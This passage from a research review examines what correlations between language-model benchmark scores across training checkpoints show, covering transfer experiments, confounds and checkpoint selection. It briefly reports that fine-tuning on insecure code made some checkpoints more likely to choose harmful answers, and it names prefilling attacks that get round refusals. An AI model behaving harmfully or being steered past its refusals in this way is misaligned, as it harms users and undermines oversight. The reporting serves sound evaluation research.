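| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety label (average) | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

A gain of 0.012 means that, out of 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, using two abilities instead of one puts about one more pair in the right order. For refusal and over-refusal, the gain is about six pairs. These results broadly agree with the correlations. One ability is nearly enough for capability benchmarks, whether or not they share a label, while safety benchmarks with the same label differ more.

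The 0.062 may depend on how the benchmarks were scored. In this formula, a higher ability always means more correct answers, so a single ability can't describe a model that does well on refusal because it does badly on over-refusal. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behavior to avoid this problem when comparing them with capability. If they didn't also reverse the over-refusal scores, much of the 0.062 may come from the two scales running in opposite directions, and a single tendency to refuse might still explain both sets of scores.

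A small gain is also weaker evidence of a shared ability than it seems. If a benchmark mixes very easy questions with very hard ones, difficulty alone predicts most of the answers, so the AUC is high for both versions and a second ability has little room to improve it. The narrow confidence intervals, such as 0.060 to 0.064 for refusal and over-refusal, come from resampling the questions, not the models.

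The two methods give different results for a few pairs. CALM, a bias benchmark, correlates at 0.57 with EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark about whether two database records describe the same thing, yet using two abilities improves the AUC by 0.063. Both results can hold because a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two thirds of the variance in one ranking unexplained by the other, so many models can be much better at one benchmark than at the other.

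The same test could help explain the correlation of 0.43 between SST-2 and IMDB. If IMDB is just a harder version of the same task, one ability per checkpoint should be enough, with higher difficulties for the IMDB reviews. A gain near zero would support this explanation, while a clear gain would suggest that something affects the two datasets separately. Flipped-label scores suit the test because they vary so much between checkpoints that difficulty alone can't predict most of the answers.

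### Underspecified concepts and general ability

Desai and colleagues point out that benchmark papers often describe their concepts too vaguely to show why two benchmarks disagree. When two bias benchmarks disagree, one may be faulty, or they may define bias differently. The labels also depend on the researchers' judgment. Splitting "unsafe behavior" into weapons knowledge and sycophancy, for example, would change the averages.

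Their other main caveat is that they didn't remove general ability from the correlations. This could hide a real difference between reasoning and knowledge, as an invented example shows. Suppose each reasoning benchmark correlates at 0.7 with general ability and each knowledge benchmark at 0.9, and that reasoning benchmarks also share a specific skill that adds 0.10 to their correlation:

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation | After removing general ability |
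|---|---|---|
| Both reasoning | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.10 = 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0 |
| Both knowledge | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0 |

The raw correlations suggest that reasoning isn't a separate concept, because reasoning benchmarks correlate more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with each other. The specific skill appears only after general ability is removed. The gains in AUC follow the same order, smallest for two knowledge benchmarks and largest for two reasoning benchmarks, so something similar may be happening in the real data. Desai and colleagues suggest repeating their analysis after regressing out the first principal component.

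In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) modeled general ability explicitly. They compared six possible structures for the abilities underlying performance on six capability benchmarks, using answers from more than 4,000 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They preferred one general factor plus a specific factor for each benchmark, which predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a general factor alone. Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, also reached 0.95 but were the worst at reproducing the correlations between questions.

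General ability therefore leaves something unexplained, and the benchmark a question belongs to accounts for only part of it. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted the data well. Under every structure, some questions from different benchmarks also remained correlated, which Hardy and colleagues attribute partly to shared features of the tests.

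Training choices can also make scores correlate across benchmarks that share no concept. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, instruction tuning was associated with a higher specific factor for IFEval, which tests instruction following, and a lower one for MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The MuSR estimate was much less reliable. If that effect is real, the two benchmarks could correlate negatively just because some developers tune their models more heavily to follow instructions, and controlling for general ability wouldn't remove that correlation.

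## Interpreting high and low correlations and acting on them

A correlation of 0.6 is desirable between two tests of sentiment but a warning sign between a test of sentiment and a test of topic. The table lists possible explanations for each kind of result and a check that would help distinguish them.

| Correlation | Concepts | Explanations still open | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Same | The shared concept, the same labels or format, general ability, a shared trend | Change the labels or format of one dataset, and add a dataset with the same format but another concept |
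| High | Different | General ability, a shared trend, the same format, concepts that overlap more than their names suggest | Detrend or regress out general ability, then change the format of one dataset |
| Near zero | Same | Noise, scores at the floor or ceiling, different sets of labels, separate methods for each dataset, different definitions of the concept | Measure reliability and spread, then give both datasets the same labels |
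| Near zero | Different | Separate concepts, noise, too little variation | Find out whether each dataset correlates with another test of its own concept |
| Negative | Same | Scores that run in opposite directions, a default answer that suits only one dataset, a control that contains the concept | Look at the scoring and the share of each answer, then recalculate without the control |
| Negative | Different | One tendency with opposite scoring (as with refusal and over-refusal), competition during training, chance | Reverse one score and test whether a single ability predicts both sets of answers, then add rows |

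Whether a correlation is "high" or "near zero" depends on how it compares with $\sqrt{R_A R_B}$, the most that the two reliabilities allow, so there is no fixed cut-off. If that limit is 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.45 is high. If the correlation is in the middle, like the 0.43 between SST-2 and IMDB, the checks in both rows for datasets with the same concept are needed.

### Two invented cases

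Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has a general ability to keep track of changes. In dataset A, people in short stories move objects around, and the model writes down where an object ended up. In dataset B, short programs change the values of variables, and the model picks the final value from four options. Datasets C and D are controls that require no tracking. In C, the model gives a simple fact from the same kind of story, and in D, it picks a program's language from four options.

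Across 200 checkpoints, A and B correlate at 0.62. Both columns have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.5, so the 200 checkpoints count as 120 independent ones, and the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.72. The correlation is high and the concept is the same, which leaves the explanations in the first row of the table:

- The format can't explain the result, because A and B have different formats, vocabulary and subject matter.
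- A shared trend explains little of it. After detrending, the correlation is still 0.58.
- General ability explains little too. The average of C and D correlates at only 0.20 with A and 0.25 with B, and regressing it out lowers 0.58 to 0.56. The reliabilities of C and D are around 0.85, so these low values aren't just noise.

The evidence here supports a general capability. The model's ability to track changes in stories rises and falls with its ability to track changes in programs, and the obvious alternative explanations don't account for this.

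Suppose two datasets test whether a model recognises sarcasm, one in tweets and one in headlines, and scores on them correlate at 0.12 across 40 checkpoints. This low correlation doesn't by itself show that the model treats the two kinds of sarcasm as unrelated.

The split halves correlate at only 0.40 for the tweets and 0.30 for the headlines, which gives reliabilities of 0.57 and 0.46. Even a perfect correlation would therefore be measured as about 0.51. With an autocorrelation of 0.3 in both columns, the 40 checkpoints carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the confidence interval around the observed correlation of 0.12 runs from −0.23 to 0.44. Dividing both ends by 0.51 gives a range of −0.45 to 0.86 for the true correlation.

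The researcher therefore can't tell whether the model uses one method for both datasets or two unrelated ones. Quadrupling the number of questions would raise the limit from 0.51 to 0.81, but with only 40 checkpoints the range for the true correlation would still be roughly 0.8 wide, so the researcher also needs more checkpoints.

### Why correlation can't show a shared mechanism

Even the correlation of 0.62 between stories and programs doesn't show that the model uses the same internal mechanism for both. If some stretches of training contain many programming tutorials, which explain in prose how variables change, they could strengthen two separate mechanisms at once, and the scores would correlate.

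Models that behave similarly can also differ internally. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of one partly trained model and varied only the last 500 million tokens of pre-training. After identical fine-tuning, the six scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusal and capability. They then ended up very different after identical further training, so they must already have differed in some way that those scores did not measure.

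Researchers can learn more from an intervention than from a correlation. They train the model on dataset A, keep B out of the training, and measure how much the score on B changes. If the score improves, training on A must have changed something that B also depends on. A general trend over pre-training can't be the reason, because the researchers caused the change. Repeating the experiment with A and B swapped can also show whether A helps B more than B helps A, which a correlation can't show because it is the same in both directions.

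Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, did this with Llama 3.2 3B. They fine-tuned it separately on nine datasets with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone, and tested each version on all the tasks. These are the accuracies for three sentiment datasets and one about toxic language:

| Training data | Flipkart (product reviews) | Amazon (product reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) | Toxicity |
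|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 31.8% | 51.5% | 38.5% |
| Flipkart | 92.7% | 38.7% | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| Amazon | 40.0% | 61.3% | 69.1% | 47.9% |
| IMDB | 85.6% | 31.4% | 91.5% | 46.4% |
| Toxicity | 83.9% | 32.8% | 51.0% | 85.3% |

The Flipkart and Amazon datasets both contain product reviews, but training on Amazon lowered accuracy on Flipkart by 24 points. Training on toxic language raised it by 20 points, nearly as much as training on film reviews did. Krishna and colleagues conclude that similarity between datasets often doesn't explain transfer, and that less visible properties, such as the balance of labels and the length of answers, matter more.

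The labels probably explain much of this table. About 81% of Flipkart reviews are positive, so a model that always answered "positive" would score about 81%, and the scores of 84% and 86% are only slightly better. Amazon reviews have five possible star ratings, while Flipkart reviews have three labels, so a model just trained on Amazon reviews may answer with the wrong kind of label. After the model was trained on MNLI, its accuracy on Flipkart fell to 5.9%. Always answering "neutral", which is also an MNLI label, would score 4.9%, so it seems unlikely that the model had forgotten how to recognise a positive review.

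The correlations between columns show the same thing. Across the original model and the nine fine-tuned versions, Flipkart correlates at 0.49 with IMDB and at −0.01 with Amazon. Someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that the model judges two kinds of product review by different methods, when the sets of labels could be the whole reason. (With ten rows, both figures are very uncertain.)

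In one experiment, Krishna and colleagues raised the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart training data from about 20% to 50%. Accuracy on IMDB after training dropped from 77% to 58%, and the gain over the original model shrank from 26 points to 6, because the model labeled too many film reviews negative. They suggest that it had learned to associate length with a negative verdict, since negative Flipkart reviews are longer than positive ones. If so, both the transfer and its loss depended partly on a surface pattern.

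Transfer between code and mathematics was also uneven. Training on code raised accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, by 9.4 points, while training on mathematics lowered accuracy on code by 1.1 points. Part of the gain may come from answer length, because the code answers were about as long as GSM8K answers. Training on Goat, a dataset of short arithmetic problems with much shorter answers, raised GSM8K accuracy by only 3.6 points.

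These results show that an intervention needs controls as much as a correlation does. In the invented case of stories and programs, the researcher could train on four versions of the data:

| Training data | Change on the programs (B) |
|---|---|
| Stories with tracking questions (A) | +12 points |
| The same stories with shuffled answers | +2 points |
| Stories with simple questions (C) | +3 points |
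| Nothing | 0 points |

If several repeats gave similar numbers, neither practice with stories nor practice in answering questions could explain most of the 12 points. Krishna and colleagues tried a control with wrong labels on Amazon reviews, and accuracy on IMDB was almost the same as with correct labels (48.8% and 48.7%). This would suggest that the labels hardly matter for transfer, but they report 69.1% for correct labels in their main results and don't explain the discrepancy.

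Even a clean transfer result doesn't prove a shared mechanism, because training can build a new method instead of strengthening an old one. The most direct test would be to disable the parts of the network that A depends on and check whether the model then fails on B.

A less demanding intervention is to change the model's parameters at random. *Neural Thickets* (2026) found that small random changes to a pre-trained model fairly often improve its performance on a task, and that the changes that help one task most tend to hurt others. A researcher could make a few hundred such changes, score each altered model on A and B, and correlate the scores. The altered models have no order in time, so trends and autocorrelation couldn't affect the result. A strong correlation would show that A and B are sensitive to the same changes, though it wouldn't identify the mechanism either.

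### Choosing a checkpoint to fine-tune

Developers usually fine-tune the last checkpoint of a training run. If tests that take little compute could predict how well a checkpoint responds to further training, developers might sometimes find that an earlier one is a better choice.

Wen and colleagues tried this with OLMo3-32B. From the few checkpoints with consistent results across their suite of tests, they picked one from 4.5 trillion tokens that did well and one from 4.9 trillion that did badly. Both then received the same further training:

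| Further training | Test | 4.5 trillion | 4.9 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPQA (very hard science questions) | 36.3% | 29.8% |
| General instructions, with 2% safety examples | Robustness to prefilling attacks (a way of getting round a model's refusals) | 53% | 21% |

The weaker checkpoint had seen 9% more text, so a lack of training can't explain why it was weaker. The 4.5-trillion checkpoint also beat some neighbouring checkpoints that the researchers added afterwards, and the final checkpoints of pre-training and mid-training. Those later checkpoints were better on tests that resemble the fine-tuning data, so the best choice depends on what a developer wants from the model.

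This evidence is encouraging but weak. Even if the suite had no predictive value, the checkpoint with the better scores would come out ahead on two unrelated tests a quarter of the time. The comparison with neighbouring checkpoints makes luck less likely, but they all come from one region of one training run. The 6.5-point gap on GPQA is also fairly small. If the two checkpoints' errors were independent, its standard error would be 4.7 points on the 198-question version of GPQA and 3.1 points on the 448-question version. Test noise is much less likely to explain the 32-point gap in robustness.

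Another experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the general idea that the starting checkpoint matters. They fine-tuned many checkpoints on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The same data made some checkpoints measurably more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely.

A single comparison can easily mislead when the differences are small. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) measured the effect of training on artificial bracket sequences for a short phase before normal pre-training, in 12 pairs of models. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the effect changed sign in five or six of the 12 pairs when the researchers averaged over several checkpoints instead of using one. On practical tasks, where the effects were large compared with the noise, the sign didn't change in any pair.

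The further training also adds randomness. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed the parameters of one sensitive checkpoint by only $10^{-5}$ and continued pre-training. After 200 steps, 16.2% of the model's benchmark answers differed from those of an unchanged copy, although the loss was nearly the same. Many of those changes may cancel out in the overall score, and fine-tuning may be more stable than pre-training. Still, it would make sense to fine-tune each checkpoint several times before attributing the result to the checkpoint.

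Other work also found that a later checkpoint isn't always better, though it gives less reason to search for a single best one. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pre-training on a set of conversations. With longer pre-training, the loss on similar conversations kept falling, but the loss on a different set levelled off or rose slightly. In direct comparisons of chat quality, the late checkpoints were about as good as the final one.

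A convincing test of checkpoint selection would involve fine-tuning perhaps 20 checkpoints, chosen without regard to their scores, and correlating their scores before and after fine-tuning. Twenty independent checkpoints would be enough to distinguish a correlation of about 0.45 from zero. Fine-tuning that many checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter model is expensive, which may be why nobody seems to have done it.

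### Whether rankings survive fine-tuning

The most systematic evidence on this question comes from much smaller models. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, a study from Google DeepMind, Google Research and the Swiss university EPFL, pre-trained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference works, at two sizes. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same instructions. For each of 20 benchmarks, they correlated the nine accuracies before fine-tuning with the nine after it:

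| Benchmark | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | −0.31 | 0.32 |
| MNLI (entailment) | −0.34 | 0.53 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | −0.07 | −0.43 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

A developer choosing between these mixtures could rely on HellaSwag scores from before fine-tuning to predict HellaSwag scores afterwards. Even with only nine rows, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.99 runs from 0.95 to nearly 1. The correlation for WiC in the larger model, at the other end of the table, is much less certain. Its interval runs from −0.85 to 0.33, so it isn't clear that high scores before fine-tuning lead to low scores after it. Guessing gives 50% on WiC, and models this small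 may do little better.

Fan and colleagues also correlated different benchmarks with each other. Within commonsense reasoning, the average correlation was negative, so a mixture that helped on one benchmark often hurt on another. Although HellaSwag predicts itself very well, it may therefore be a poor guide to commonsense reasoning as a whole. Science benchmarks correlated more strongly with each other in the larger model, averaging 0.50 before fine-tuning, compared with 0.24 in the smaller one.

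By contrast, the average correlation between the models' confidence before and after fine-tuning was 0.66 for the smaller model but only 0.41 for the larger. Confidence may therefore be a worse guide than accuracy to how a larger model will do after fine-tuning.

Larger models can also change rank during fine-tuning. *No Second Run* (2026) followed the fine-tuning of two 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. On BFCL, a test of whether models call software functions correctly, 801-30B-A3B started behind Qwen3-30B-A3B (31.3 against 40.0) but finished ahead (48.7 against 46.3). It gained 8.6 points for every tenfold increase in training steps, while Qwen3 gained 3.3. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems, 801-30B-A3B started ahead and extended its lead. The starting scores come from an early stage of fine-tuning, so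 the reversal on BFCL shows that early scores can mislead, but it doesn't directly test whether pre-training scores do.

*Before They Can Solve* (2026) found no reversal in ranking among three base models that received identical fine-tuning. They scored 28.5, 53.1 and 61.2 on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems, and the public scores of their developers' own fine-tuned versions follow the same order. The base models also ranked in this order on three tests. The agreement is weak evidence by itself, since any one ranking of three models would match another by chance one time in six, but it is unsurprising because the models are so far apart. Rankings are probably easiest to reverse when the starting scores are close, as they tend to be for neighbouring checkpoints or similar data mixtures.

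Sometimes the highest score is even a bad sign. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for different lengths of time and then applied reinforcement learning. Their method has the model write $g$ answers to each problem and learns from the differences between right and wrong ones. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the variance within a group of answers is

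$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the expected variance in correctness across eight answers is 0.22 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.009 when $p$ is 0.01, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn from. Long fine-tuning can make a model give nearly the same answer every time, which pushes $p$ towards 0 or 1 on each problem. The longer Aphale and Liu had fine-tuned their model, the worse it did after reinforcement learning. The share of problems it could solve within ten attempts fell from 81% to 48%. Scores before reinforcement learning correlated negatively with scores after it, so the checkpoint that scored highest beforehand would have been a poor choice.

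### Using fewer tests or more

If two tests correlate strongly, running both may be a waste of money. How much one loses by dropping test B and predicting its scores from test A depends on

$$\text{typical error} = \sigma_B\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of the scores on B. If this is 20 points, a correlation of 0.99 leaves an error of about 3 points, 0.95 leaves 6, and 0.43 leaves 18. Predicting IMDB from SST-2 would therefore be hardly better than assuming the average score for every checkpoint.

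When correlations are high, a few questions can predict accuracy on many tasks. Krumdick and colleagues predicted accuracy on 112 tasks from 16 questions. Because some questions need 60 times as many tokens as others, they also tried choosing questions by the information each gives per token. This cut the tokens needed to reach an average error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the questions that needed the fewest tokens, regardless of information, worked badly. For a fixed number of questions, spreading them over more tasks also improved the predictions, which is a good argument for taking a small sample from many tests rather than a large sample from a few.

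An error of 7 points is acceptable for a rough profile of a new model but too large for choosing between two models that are 3 points apart. The predictions also rely on patterns among 55 other models, and the main analysis left out reasoning models. A new kind of model may not follow those patterns. Similarly, two benchmarks that correlate across finished models may not correlate across checkpoints from a single training run.

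Low or unstable correlations, like those Boglioni and colleagues found between unfamiliar test sets, call for more tests. The number needed depends on the tests' average correlation $\bar r$. If one averages the scores on $k$ tests, the expected correlation with the average of $k$ other tests of the same kind is

$$\frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

A reliability of 0.8 requires four tests if their average correlation is 0.5, ten if it is 0.3, and 36 if it is 0.1. At 0.1, it is usually better to look for groups of tests that do correlate and report a score for each group, because an average over nearly unrelated tests describes none of them well.

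A smaller set of tests also needs occasional checking against the full set, because a high correlation measured on models trained in one way may not hold for models trained differently. Once developers start training for the remaining tests, scores on those tests can rise without any change in scores on the dropped ones. Running the full set on every fifth or tenth model would show whether the old correlations still hold.
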